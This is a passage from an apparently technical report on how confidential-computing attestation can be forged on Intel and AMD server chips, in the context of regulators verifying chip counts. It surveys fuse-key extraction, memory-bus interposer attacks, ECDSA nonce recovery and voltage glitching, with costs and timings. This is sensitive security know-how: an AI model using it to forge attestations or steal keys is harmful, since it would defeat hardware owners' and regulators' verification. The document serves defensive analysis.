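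Positive Technologies and Intel both have a stake in this dispute. The Positive Technologies press release recommends the company's own security products, and heise notes that the United States has had the company on an embargo list since 2021, amid allegations that it helped Russian intelligence services. But the company published the Fuse Encryption Keys, which others can test, and Intel has disputed what the extractions mean without denying that they happened.

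If the manufacturer configured a machine properly and the owner installs the updates, the known attacks should not reach its individual secret, *F_i*. Intel's argument holds for that secret but not for the shared key, *G*, because one neglected machine is enough to reveal it. Careful owners then lose half of their protection.

Under a chip-counting regime, even the first half of the argument is weak, because the suspect controls the updates and perhaps the configuration. According to Intel's 2020 paper, four of the eight chip families it covers have no hardware protection against reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware. Gemini Lake has this protection, but only if the computer's manufacturer enabled it and supported it in the start-up firmware, so a state that assembles its own servers could leave it off.

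The case matters much less for ordinary cloud customers because, as heise points out, Ermolov attacked a discontinued budget processor, and nobody runs confidential computing for hospitals on those. Positive Technologies warns that newer Intel systems share the design weakness around the Fuse Encryption Key, which could become critical if someone finds a new way to run code inside their management engines. The company has demonstrated the extraction only on the two old families.

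### What an attacker still needs from each chip

To impersonate chip *i*, an attacker needs both the Global Wrapping Key, which cannot itself sign an attestation report, and *F_i*, which only chip *i* contains. With these, the attacker can compute *S_i* and from it the chip's Provisioning Certification Key, which is enough to emulate the chip on any computer.

If obtaining the shared key costs *c_G* and reading one chip's fuses costs *c_F*, impersonating *n* chips costs

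*c_G* + *n* × *c_F*.

The attacker incurs the first term once for the entire family. The second term grows with each chip attacked, and only it protects the family once *G* has leaked. If the fuses can be read through a debugging connection, *c_F* may be little more than the cost of a technician's time. If that route is closed, the attacker needs the microscope and destroys the chip in the process. An outsider must also obtain each chip, while an owner who wants to cheat already has one.

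The individual secrets limit the damage. Intel draws each chip's secret at random, so knowing the secrets of a thousand chips does not help an attacker find the secret of another.

### Why a higher version number does not help

The management engine mixes the security version number into its keys with HMAC, a public formula for hashing a message together with a secret key. For version *v*, roughly,

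*K_v* = HMAC(*S_i*, label ‖ *v*),

where the label is a fixed piece of text that says what the key is for. As with a hash chain, someone who has copied only *K*₃ cannot get *K*₄. An attacker who has *S_i* simply puts 4 into the formula, as the chip does. Versions 5 and 6 are no harder, and the attacker can compute their keys before Intel has written the firmware.

In the management engine's recovery procedure, Intel generates a new attestation key for the chip and encrypts it so that only the new version's provisioning key can decrypt it. An attacker who has the chipset key can derive that provisioning key and decrypt the new attestation key too. Intel acknowledged in 2020 that once someone has compromised the engine's unchangeable start-up code, TCB recovery "cannot be done securely anymore".

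In SGX, an attacker who had stolen the root provisioning key would compute the same new private key as the chip, so Intel's new certificate would work for both.

### Intel's response through the attestation service

In 2024 Lauverjat reassured readers that Intel would revoke the affected processors if the weakness ever led to a complete compromise. Its attestation system would pass on the revocation automatically, and verifiers would reject reports from those processors without anyone having to update anything.

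Intel's announced response in 2026 was much milder. On 8 April Intel acknowledged the report and promised to update its attestation service so that the data for the affected platform would refer to a security advisory. It later confirmed on its forum that it had made "informational changes" for one of the two affected processor versions. Neither notice mentions revocation. Intel revised the advisory, Intel (2022), to cover the new finding. The advisory rates the problem as medium, at 5.8 out of 10, and offers no mitigations beyond existing guidance on configuration, updates and physical security. A verifier that wants to reject these chips may have to write its own rule, as Lauverjat had suggested to risk-averse users.

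There are understandable reasons for this. Intel cannot revoke only the compromised chips, because a remote verifier cannot tell whether a chip's fuses have been copied. It would have to revoke the entire family, including chips with honest owners, over an attack that requires physical access to each machine. Because these are old budget processors, few people would have noticed whether Intel revoked them or not. With a current AI accelerator, the maker would have to either accept reports that might be forged or cut off every chip of that model. Intel's handling of Gemini Lake is weak evidence of which it would choose.

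### HDCP: device keys that reveal the master secret

Individual keys limit the damage from a leak only if they are independent of one another. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed to encrypt video between a player and a screen, gave every device its own key, but the keys were not independent.

A central authority holds a secret table of numbers, the 40 × 40 matrix *S*. Each device has a public vector *v*, a list of 40 digits of which 20 are ones and 20 are zeros. Its private key is another list of 40 numbers,

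*u* = *S* *v*,

with all arithmetic done modulo 2⁵⁶, which means keeping only the last 56 binary digits. When a player A meets a screen B, they exchange public vectors. The player computes *u_A* · *v_B* and the screen computes *u_B* · *v_A*. If *S* is symmetric, the two results are equal, and the devices use the number as a shared secret.

The weakness is that *u* depends linearly on *v*. For example, if the scheme used two numbers instead of 40 and the rows of *S* were (2, 3) and (3, 5), a device with public vector (1, 0) would have the private key (2, 3), and one with (0, 1) would have (3, 5). A third device, with (1, 1), would have (5, 8), the sum of the other two. An attacker who extracts the first two keys has recovered all of *S* and can compute the third key without touching the third device.

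In the full scheme, the master secret *S* has 1,600 unknown entries, and each extracted device key supplies 40 equations. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that 40 keys are enough if every valid public vector is a combination of their 40 public vectors. A desktop computer can then recover *S* in a few seconds. In the paper's trials, 40 random keys met this condition 29.5 per cent of the time, and a collection of 50 contained a suitable set 99.9 per cent of the time. Public vectors are freely available from devices, so an attacker could choose a suitable set before opening any of them. A manufacturer might not need to open any, because the licence offered 10,000 key pairs for $16,000.

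HDCP's revocation list blocked public vectors one at a time, so somebody with the master matrix could make new ones that were not on it. Crosby and colleagues concluded that having the authority sign each public vector would stop invented devices but not copies of real ones. They thought the design was weak because the designers wanted it to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, too few for the standard public-key methods of the time.

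Nine years later the master key appeared online. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* dates the first reports to 14 September 2010 and Intel's confirmation to 16 September. Intel did not know how anyone had obtained the key, so the leak does not prove that someone carried out the 2001 attack. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* noted that the total defeat Crosby and colleagues predicted had apparently arrived, because anyone could now make valid device keys and, after recording two devices' opening exchange, decrypt what followed. According to TechSpot, Intel told reporters that the many licensed manufacturers would go on using HDCP and that the law offered remedies against circumvention devices. Developers used the key in open-source hardware that inserts new pixels into a protected video stream, which bunniestudios' *Implementation of MITM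 Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* describes.

A chip maker can avoid this failure by drawing device keys at random, as Intel did for Gemini Lake, or by deriving them from a master secret with a one-way function, so that the master cannot be recovered from any number of device keys. Either way, the maker may still have extensive access to the chips' secrets. heise reports that Intel keeps its copies of the root provisioning keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, in a protected data centre. Intel says that it erases the root sealing keys after programming them, so a thief who stole the provisioning keys could forge attestations but could not decrypt the owners' stored data. Positive Technologies also believes that Intel has an internal debugging module that can read the fuse secrets of any chip it runs on, though the researchers have never seen the module.

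The table compares what follows from each kind of leak, assuming that the thief gets the secret and nothing else.

| Leaked secret | What the thief must still take from each chip | What the thief can do | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key (one chip's root secret) | Nothing | Answer as that chip at every security level | One chip |
| Shared key that encrypts chip secrets, as on Gemini Lake | The encrypted secret in its fuses | Answer as any chip whose fuses the thief has read | Potentially the whole family, since a verifier cannot tell which chips those are |
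| Shared key that chips use directly to sign | Nothing | Answer as any chip of the model | Every chip of the model |
| Master secret that generates device keys, as in HDCP | Nothing | Answer as any device and invent new ones | Every device in the scheme |
| Factory key database | Nothing | Answer as any chip in the database, at current and later security levels | Every chip in the database |
| Signing root | Nothing | Certify invented chips, or new keys in the names of real ones | Every chip whose certificate depends on that root |

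## Intel servers: attestation keys taken through the memory bus

Cloud companies run confidential computing on Intel's Xeon server processors, not on budget chips like Gemini Lake. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks on Xeon servers, three of which also work in some form on AMD's. In each, the attacker puts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and one of its memory modules, without opening the processor. One of them, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to copy a server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), the key that Intel certifies.

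### Encrypting a terabyte of memory

A processor has little room for data on the chip, so enclaves keep most of their data in ordinary memory modules, and the processor encrypts it on the way out. The first SGX machines also checked the data's integrity (whether someone had altered it) and freshness (whether someone had replaced it with an older value). They used a tree of counters in which each write to memory raised a counter, other counters protected that one, and the topmost counters never left the chip.

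The tree needs more levels as the memory it protects grows. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory, but takes up memory itself and adds another access that slows programs down. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) puts the practical limit of the old design at 256 megabytes. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, a roughly 2,000-fold increase that would have required four more levels.

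Intel's server processors no longer use the tree. They encrypt each block of memory with AES-XTS, a deterministic method whose output depends only on the key, the address and the data. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears in the memory module both times. The processor no longer has to store and check a counter for every block, but it cannot determine whether a block that decrypts correctly is the latest version.

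Intel disclosed this limitation in the paper by Johnson and colleagues, where a table shows that the server design does not protect integrity or freshness against physical attacks. The table lists confidentiality as protected, but a footnote says this holds only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. The researchers who later observed the memory bus therefore used a kind of attack that Intel had excluded four years earlier. However, the same paper opens by describing hardware owners who want to tell customers that they need not trust the owner with their data. A customer who heard that might reasonably have assumed that it covered physical attacks by the owner.

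### What repeated ciphertext reveals

Suppose a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address and updates it every second. Someone watching the bus sees only two different ciphertexts for that address. Once they work out which one means "yes", perhaps by submitting a question with a known answer, they can read every answer stored there.

This works when a program handles a secret in small pieces, each with few possible values, as programs that make digital signatures often do. It would not work on a random 256-bit key stored in one piece, because the observer would need a dictionary with an entry for every possible key.

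SGX signs its attestation reports with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). For every signature the signer picks a new secret random number *k*, called a nonce. From *k* it computes a number *r*, and then

*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) / *k* mod *n*,

where *d* is the private key, *z* is a hash of the message and *n* is a fixed public number. ("Mod *n*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, and dividing by *k* means finding the number that gives the right remainder when multiplied by *k*.) The signature consists of *r* and *s*, and anyone can compute *z* from the message. That leaves two unknowns, *k* and *d*, in one equation. If *k* leaks, only *d* is left:

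*d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) / *r* mod *n*.

For example, if *n* = 23, *z* = 9, *r* = 4 and *s* = 12, and an observer learns that *k* was 5, then *s* × *k* − *z* is 51, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 23. Dividing by *r* means finding the number that, when multiplied by 4, also leaves a remainder of 5. The private key is therefore 7, since 4 × 7 is 28, or 23 + 5. In practice *n* has about 256 bits, but a computer can do the same calculation in almost no time.

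The signing program computes *r* by multiplying a point on the curve by the nonce *k*. To save time, it processes *k* a few bits at a time and looks up a precomputed value in a table for each group of bits. With four bits at a time, the table has 16 values, and a 256-bit nonce takes 64 look-ups. An observer who can recognise the encrypted form of all 16 values can work out the whole nonce. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key in this way from a single signature. Attacks that leak only a few bits of each nonce usually have to combine many signatures.

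Constant-time signing code, whose running time and memory addresses do not depend on the secret, is a good defence against many side channels. It does not help much here, because the program still has to put the chosen value somewhere in memory, and the observer recognises it.

### Four attacks in twelve months

WireTap, which researchers disclosed on 30 September 2025, used this weakness on servers with DDR4, the older of the two memory standards in common use. According to The Hacker News (2025), it recovered the signing key from SGX's Quoting Enclave, the Intel-supplied enclave that signs attestation reports. The attack took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), a survey by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses such servers. The researchers demonstrated the attack against four blockchain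 networks. On the test network of one of these, Secret, they joined with a forged report and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. Researchers had already obtained Secret's master secret in 2022.

Battering RAM, also for DDR4, came out at about the same time from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Unlike WireTap, which only observes memory traffic, it interferes with memory access. Its interposer makes two different addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker move encrypted data in and out of areas that should be inaccessible. Johnson and colleagues had warned that no hardware could detect one form of this double addressing while the machine was running, so Intel's firmware checks for it once, during start-up. Battering RAM's board behaves normally during that check and starts the double addressing later. Keysight (2025), an analysis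 by a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that attackers could read and write SGX enclave memory, and could falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines as Intel's TDX does.

Four weeks after WireTap, TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. DDRop followed in September 2026.

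| Attack | Memory and platforms | Cost of equipment | Time or access needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4; Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | A copied attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4; Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Access to enclave memory; false AMD reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | A copied PCK |
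| DDRop | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | Minutes to install, then software only | False reports from a genuine TDX server |

These prices surprised people because earlier estimates were much higher. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that an attacker could learn secrets by watching which memory addresses an enclave used, since the processor does not encrypt them. Chuang and colleagues cite that work for a price of around $170,000 for a set-up of this kind, and call such figures vastly overestimated. They built theirs with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated laboratory instruments from second-hand marketplaces. The price was lower because they tried to build the set-up cheaply. Memory buses had not become easier to attack in the meantime, and DDR5 is harder to monitor than DDR4 because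 it is faster.

DDRop's $159 figure assumes a batch of ten and excludes assembly and research. The cost figures also leave out the expertise of all four teams, which money does not buy quickly. But a later attacker can skip much of the work, because the Battering RAM and DDRop researchers published what others need to build their boards. Anyone who argues that a key is safe because the equipment to extract it is expensive should probably give the date of that assessment.

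### Why the PCK matters more than an attestation key

WireTap and TEE.fail both forged reports, but they extracted different keys. WireTap extracted an attestation key, which the server can replace by generating a new one and certifying it with the PCK.

TEE.fail took the PCK itself from a different Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave. Chuang and colleagues noticed that SGX and TDX both rely on this enclave. With a copy of the PCK, they could create and certify their own attestation keys on any computer, without Intel's Quoting Enclave, and then sign reports for either technology. Replacing the server's attestation key does not stop this, because the thief can still use the PCK to certify new keys.

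Verifiers followed their rules in giving the forged reports Intel's best status, UpToDate, because the stolen PCK's certificate belonged to a genuine server with every update installed. No update existed that would have stopped the attack, so the verifiers had no higher level to demand. UpToDate means that the owner has installed all the fixes Intel requires, even if there are known attacks that those fixes don't stop.

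*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX report that verified as UpToDate even though its measurements were nonsensical. A verifier that compares measurements with a list of approved software would have rejected that report, but a forger can copy approved measurements as easily as invent nonsensical ones.

Chuang and colleagues then tested services that depend on these reports. On BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, a dishonest operator could read confidential settings and trade ahead of users without detection. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check with a report borrowed from a GPU in another computer. They read a private key directly out of the Secret network's enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key, which showed that protecting Intel's own enclaves would not be enough.

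The result for AMD was narrower because the extracted keys belonged to a program in a protected virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside the virtual machine. AMD's Zen 5 server processors can hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the software that manages it, which blocks earlier attacks based on repeated ciphertext, but they cannot hide it from a board on the memory bus.

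### DDRop: a false report with no stolen key

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of a check that data in encrypted memory is current, rather than the repeated ciphertext. The attack uses a board that makes a memory module discard a write without the processor noticing. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor uses it as if it were new.

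On TDX, this lets an attacker's own virtual machine access memory that only trusted firmware should control. That memory includes the launch measurement, a record of the software the virtual machine started with. The researchers started a virtual machine with software of their choice, replaced its launch measurement with that of an approved program, and requested an attestation report. The firmware read the false measurement and signed a valid report.

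In a second experiment, the researchers switched another customer's virtual machine into debugging mode, copied its memory and restored the original setting. TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks prevents this attack. It does not prevent the false launch measurement, because there the attacker changes data in their own virtual machine, under that machine's own key.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop's interposer is the first to interfere actively with DDR5. It runs at full speed, while earlier DDR5 interposers only observed traffic and had to slow the memory down to keep up, which an alert operator might notice.

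For a regulator counting chips, TEE.fail is nevertheless more serious than DDRop, because a copied PCK works without the server. DDRop's reports are wrong about the software but still come from the genuine server, so the regulator can use them to count machines but not to learn what the machines are running.

### Out of scope

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail on the day of its disclosure, 28 October 2025. Intel wrote that the work did not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning that the product was never meant to resist them. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. Both companies had taken the same position on Battering RAM a few weeks earlier. According to SecurityWeek, Intel also urged customers to protect their machines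 physically and mentioned an encryption feature on some Xeon processors that can add protection.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption of current processors with a microcode update. Servers already sold therefore cannot be repaired, and TCB recovery is of limited use because it would replace the keys without fixing the flaw. It could still shut out a thief who had copied a PCK and then lost access to the server, because the thief could not compute the new PCK. But an owner who had attacked the server once could do so again after the new key arrived.

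The companies' position is reasonable for a large cloud provider. Ritual's employee says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and argues that an interposer attack there would be "loud" because someone would have to bring the equipment in, install it and leave without a colleague talking. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering with modules during delivery, and access compelled by a government as ways around the guards. Under a chip-counting regime, both the technicians and the guards would work for the party under suspicion.

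### The key behind the forgery bot

The TEE.fail researchers also built a bot that produced fake attestations, which Intel blocked by updating its revocation lists. Intel told verifiers on its forum to make sure their copy of the list was dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, twelve days after the disclosure.

The sample verification tool supplied with the bot kept accepting its reports only because the tool's stored list was older than that. A verifier that had saved the list in October to avoid frequent downloads would have made the same error without any warning.

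This revocation was about as easy as one can be, because the researchers had told Intel about the attack and their bot was public. A verifier needs the matching certificate to use a report, so Intel could tell from the bot's output which certificate to revoke. A thief who wanted to keep using a stolen key would not tell Intel or publish the key's output. Intel's notice ends by asking anyone who suspects malicious use of a genuine key to write to its security team, which implies that Intel does not expect to find such cases on its own.

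It is hard to see how Intel could detect the use of a stolen key. Under the current scheme, verifiers check reports themselves instead of sending them to Intel. Johnson and colleagues explain that most cloud companies also download PCK certificates in bulk and serve them from a local store, so Intel doesn't see the everyday use of a certificate either. A forged signature is mathematically the same as a real one. The server keeps working after the theft, and there may be no evidence left once the attacker has removed the board.

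A thief could still be exposed if the same server appeared to respond from two cities at once, if its reports listed software that its owner never installed, or if someone involved revealed the theft. Detecting either of the first two requires a person or program that compares reports from many verifiers, and none exists for Intel's servers today. A regulator that challenged every registered chip would be much better placed to detect them, though a dishonest owner can avoid conflicting reports by letting the copy respond in place of the genuine machine.

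An attacker could also steal a processor's key months or years before the processor is installed, sell the processor second-hand and use the key later. Elod raised this possibility in November 2025 in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum. Elod asked whether Intel supported any way of giving such a machine new keys, and whether an audit and a locked enclosure could then keep them safe.

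### Which keys a factory reset replaces

Many Intel servers hold several processors, each with its own built-in secrets, but a program must get the same keys whichever processor it runs on. According to Johnson and colleagues, the processors therefore agree on a new set of secrets, called platform root keys, when someone first sets up the server. These keys are random, and Intel did not put them in the chips. Each processor encrypts a copy with its own hardware keys, and the server keeps the copies in permanent storage. Xeon Scalable servers follow this procedure even if they have only one processor.

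The server then produces a manifest, a signed file that describes its processors and contains the new provisioning root key, and sends it to Intel's registration service. The service checks that the processors are genuine, derives the PCKs the server will use, and issues certificates for them.

An SGX factory reset, which an owner starts from the machine's BIOS settings, deletes the platform keys and makes the server go through this procedure again. Intel's documents allow a fairly exact account of what changes:

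| Secret or identifier | Origin | After a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Each processor's hardware keys | Fused into the chip | Unchanged |
| Processor registration key, which signs the manifest | Derived from the hardware keys | Unchanged |
| Platform root keys, for attestation and for stored data | Generated at random by the server | Replaced |
| PCK | Derived from the platform provisioning root key | Replaced; Intel certifies the new one after registration |
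| Attestation keys | Generated on the server and certified with the PCK | Need certification with the new PCK |
| Platform Instance Identity (PIID) | Belongs to one set-up of the server | Replaced |

TEE.fail extracted the PCK, which is in the part that changes, so an honest owner of an attacked server can replace the stolen key in an afternoon without new hardware. The owner has to move any data encrypted with the old platform keys first, because it becomes unreadable. Replacing the key this way goes further than TCB recovery because the new PCK comes from a different root secret, so even a thief who had the old platform root keys could not compute it.

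The reset does not change the fused keys or the registration key, so an attacker who had those could presumably impersonate the processor when it registered again. Intel can respond by revoking the processor's own certificate. According to Intel's registration guidance, the service will not register a server if any of its processors has a revoked certificate, so a revoked processor cannot be registered again.

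A reset also does not cancel the old PCK certificate. Unless Intel revokes it, a thief can keep using the stolen key to attest under the server's old identity. Under a chip-counting regime, a dishonest owner could repeatedly copy the PCK, reset the server and register it again, collecting another valid identity each time. Intel could prevent this, because the manifest shows when the same processors register again, but the regime would have to require that each new registration automatically revoke the previous certificate.

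### Vouching for known machines

The other remedies allow for stolen keys and try to establish where the machine is and who looks after it. Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that the server with a given PIID belongs to a named owner. The statement is signed by the cloud company or someone acting for it, not by Intel. A hospital's verifier can then check that a report comes from a server the cloud company has claimed as its own, and reject one from a stranger's server.

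*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* said that no tools for endorsing servers had been released, and that operators had little reason to start until endorsements were included in the attestation report. Intel has since released a program that extracts a server's identity and signs an endorsement, and another that checks one.

The survey also seems too optimistic in presenting the factory reset as a way to recover from TEE.fail. It reasons that forged reports under the old PIID will fail against current endorsements, but a thief with the old PCK can still produce reports with the old PIID, and anyone who kept a copy of the old endorsement can supply it to match. Bronk and colleagues say that their format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, and endorsements made with Intel's tool last five years by default. The verifier is protected if Intel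 has revoked the old PCK certificate, or if the company that signed the endorsement revokes its signing certificate. Revoking the signing certificate also cancels every other endorsement signed with it, so Bronk and colleagues suggest using a separate one for each fleet or batch. They also advise short lifetimes.

An allowlist is simpler. The verifier accepts only machines on its own list of those it believes to be in safe places, and it can remove a machine at any time. Chuang and colleagues recommend this as the stricter option. Proof of Cloud, a joint effort of several blockchain projects, sends people to confirm that machines are where a hosting company says they are, but this does not scale well. According to Ritual's employee, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had controls on who could join besides checking attestation reports, or began to add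 them.

Location checks can also rely on a statement from the cloud company. Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine is running in its data centres, and Secret now admits servers with that signature automatically, while others need approval. At the time of the survey, Google had no equivalent for ordinary TDX machines. Its start-up firmware was public, so anybody could run it at home and get a report that looked the same as one from Google. A reader of the survey asked whether all this meant trusting three large cloud companies. The reply was that, for now, it does for physical custody, and that a government with power over the company remains an unsolved threat.

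All these checks reduce the number of machines worth stealing a key from, but a key copied from an endorsed, listed server still lets an attacker pass as that server. The checks work when the person vouching for the machine has no wish to attack it. A regulator who suspects a machine's owner could therefore put little trust in the owner's endorsement.

Intel's format allows the signer and the owner to be different parties, so an inspector could be the signer. The inspector would look for interposers, watch the owner carry out a factory reset, check that Intel had revoked the old certificate, sign an endorsement for the new PIID and seal the server's case. The reset would deal with Elod's second-hand processors if nobody had extracted their fused keys. After that, security would depend on the seal, because an owner who can open the case unnoticed for fifteen minutes can copy the new PCK as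 well.

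## AMD server processors: faults and firmware flaws beneath the keys

TEE.fail extracted Intel's certified key through the memory bus, but not AMD's. AMD keeps its attestation keys in a small secure processor on the same chip, with its own internal memory, which is probably why intercepting traffic to the memory modules did not expose them. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin extracted the keys by other means in 2019 and 2021. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich got genuine chips to sign false reports without extracting the keys. A firmware update can stop the false reports, but it cannot repair the fault behind the 2021 extraction.

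### How an AMD chip gets its signing key

The secure processor starts before the main cores and first runs code from a boot ROM, whose contents AMD fixes at manufacture. This code loads an AMD public key from a flash chip on the motherboard, compares the key's hash with a stored value, and uses the key to verify a small operating system. The operating system then loads the Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) firmware, which manages protected virtual machines and signs their attestation reports.

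In the first version of SEV, the firmware signed with a Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), which it computed from a 32-byte secret in the chip's fuses. The same secret produced the chip's public identifier. A customer sent the identifier to AMD's key server and got back a certificate that chained to an AMD root key.

*Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) confirmed that AMD also used that root key to sign the secure processor's firmware. Anyone who stole the private half of the key could therefore certify nonexistent chips and load altered firmware into real ones.

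### A key for the life of the chip

Buhren and colleagues studied Naples, the first generation of AMD's Epyc server processors. They found a flaw in the operating system's signature check, used it to load altered SEV firmware, and copied the CEKs of three processors. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with the stolen keys. On some motherboards an attacker could install the altered firmware remotely, through the ordinary update tool.

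AMD had fixed the flaw by the time the paper appeared, but the chips accepted any firmware with a valid AMD signature, including old versions, so an owner could reinstall the faulty one. AMD told the researchers that it could not update the boot ROM, but that an update could change a fuse setting to make the chip accept only firmware signed with a different key. This would have blocked the old versions. About a year after AMD had first heard of such flaws, the researchers checked ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found that AMD was still using the original signing key.

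Updating the firmware would not have restored trust, because the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK) did not depend on the firmware version. An extracted copy stayed valid for the life of the processor, and a remote customer could not tell whether the chip had been updated.

One copied key also endangered servers that had no flaw. Cloud companies often move virtual machines between servers, and an attacker with any valid CEK could pose as the destination. The sending server would then encrypt the customer's data for the attacker. Buhren and colleagues also describe a commercial motive for cloud companies, which could charge for SEV, run the customer's machine without it, and save memory by storing identical data from different customers only once.

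AMD received the extracted keys so that it could revoke the certificates. Two years later, *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) described the CEK as impossible to revoke. A verifier that knew which keys had been stolen could still keep its own list of chip identifiers to refuse.

### Keys tied to firmware versions

The 2019 paper recommended mixing firmware versions into the key and giving only the boot ROM access to the underlying secret. AMD adopted a similar design for SEV-SNP, the current version of SEV, which signs with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK).

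Buhren and Krachenfels worked out how AMD derives it. The method is the hash chain described for SGX, repeated for eight counters, four of which AMD has reserved for later use. Each counter can go up to 255. If *S* is the starting secret, *H* the hash function and *v*₀ the version of the first component, the boot loader, the chip computes

*A*₀ = *H*^(255−*v*₀)(*S*).

It then puts eight zero bytes in front of the result and hashes it once more, which gives the starting point for the next component's chain:

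*A*₁ = *H*^(255−*v*₁)(*H*(0 ‖ *A*₀)).

This continues up to *v*₇, the version of the microcode, and the chip turns the final value into its private key.

Anyone who has *A*₀ can compute keys for every version of every component that loads later, so AMD can repair a leak at that level only by raising *v*₀. Buhren and Krachenfels do not consider this a weakness, since whoever controls an early component controls the later ones anyway.

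AMD's key server issues certificates for firmware versions that did not exist when the chip left the factory, so AMD presumably keeps a copy of each chip's secret, as Intel does.

### A fault below the version counters

In 2021 the Berlin researchers attacked the boot ROM by briefly lowering the secure processor's supply voltage while the ROM was checking AMD's public key. Most attempts failed, but occasionally the ROM accepted the researchers' own key and then ran their code as if AMD had signed it. They needed a microcontroller (about $30) and a flash programmer (about $12).

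| Processor | Generation | Successes after tuning | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 7281 | Zen 1 (Naples) | 36 in 18,309 | 0.197% |
| Epyc 7272 | Zen 2 (Rome) | 6 in 3,467 | 0.173% |
| Epyc 72F3 | Zen 3 (Milan) | 6 in 4,653 | 0.129% |

The low success rates mattered little because each attempt took about three seconds and the equipment restarted the machine automatically. The average wait for a success was 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Successes were unevenly spread, so an unlucky attacker could wait much longer. Tuning the attack to a new processor took less than six hours to produce a first success.

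To defeat the versioned keys, the researchers had to control the version number as well as run code on the secure processor. The ROM reads *v*₀ from a label attached to the code it loads, and the researchers had written that label, setting the version to 255. The ROM then output secrets from the top of the chain, from which they computed the Zen 3 chip's valid VCEKs for every possible combination of versions. These included versions AMD had not yet released, so keeping the highest version number in reserve gave no protection.

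The attacker needs physical access to only one chip, which they can buy, and can then use its key from anywhere. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to make an official statement.

### What a firmware update cannot reach

As with Intel's TCB recovery, version-bound keys fail against an attacker who controls the step that derives them or can give it a false version number. On these chips that step begins in the boot ROM, which AMD cannot change after manufacture, so every Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 server processor already sold keeps the weakness. Verifiers can stop accepting a chip once its key is known to be stolen, but this does not prevent the owner from stealing the key of another chip.

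Under a chip-counting regime, the owner would have plenty of chips and time. Even if each processor took six hours, ten sets of equipment running around the clock could extract the keys from a thousand processors in 25 days. Giving each device its own key is a weak defence when the owner can repeat the theft this quickly.

Buhren and Krachenfels suggest two changes that could make new chips harder to attack: sensors like those in smartcards, which shut the chip down when the voltage drops suddenly, and repeated checks in the ROM code. They do not expect either to prevent every attack. A sensor may miss some kinds of voltage drop, and electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without interfering with the power supply.

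Their other proposal is to derive the key from a hash of the next component's code instead of its version number. An attacker's code would then receive its own key, which AMD would never have certified. But every update would change the key, even one unrelated to security, and newer firmware could no longer compute the older keys. The proposal also relies on the ROM hashing the right code, and a well-timed fault might interfere with that too.

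The 2021 tests covered processors only up to Zen 3, the newest generation at the time, so they do not show whether Zen 4 and Zen 5 resist the same attack.

### Four ways to mislead the secure processor

The attacks of 2026 are possible because the secure processor depends on a part of the chip that other software can configure. AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon connected by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. XCA, the ETH Zurich researchers' website about these attacks, explains that the motherboard's start-up firmware and the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines) can both change how the network behaves. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers even if the cloud company has tampered with both programs, but the secure processor relied on the network to deliver its data to the right place.

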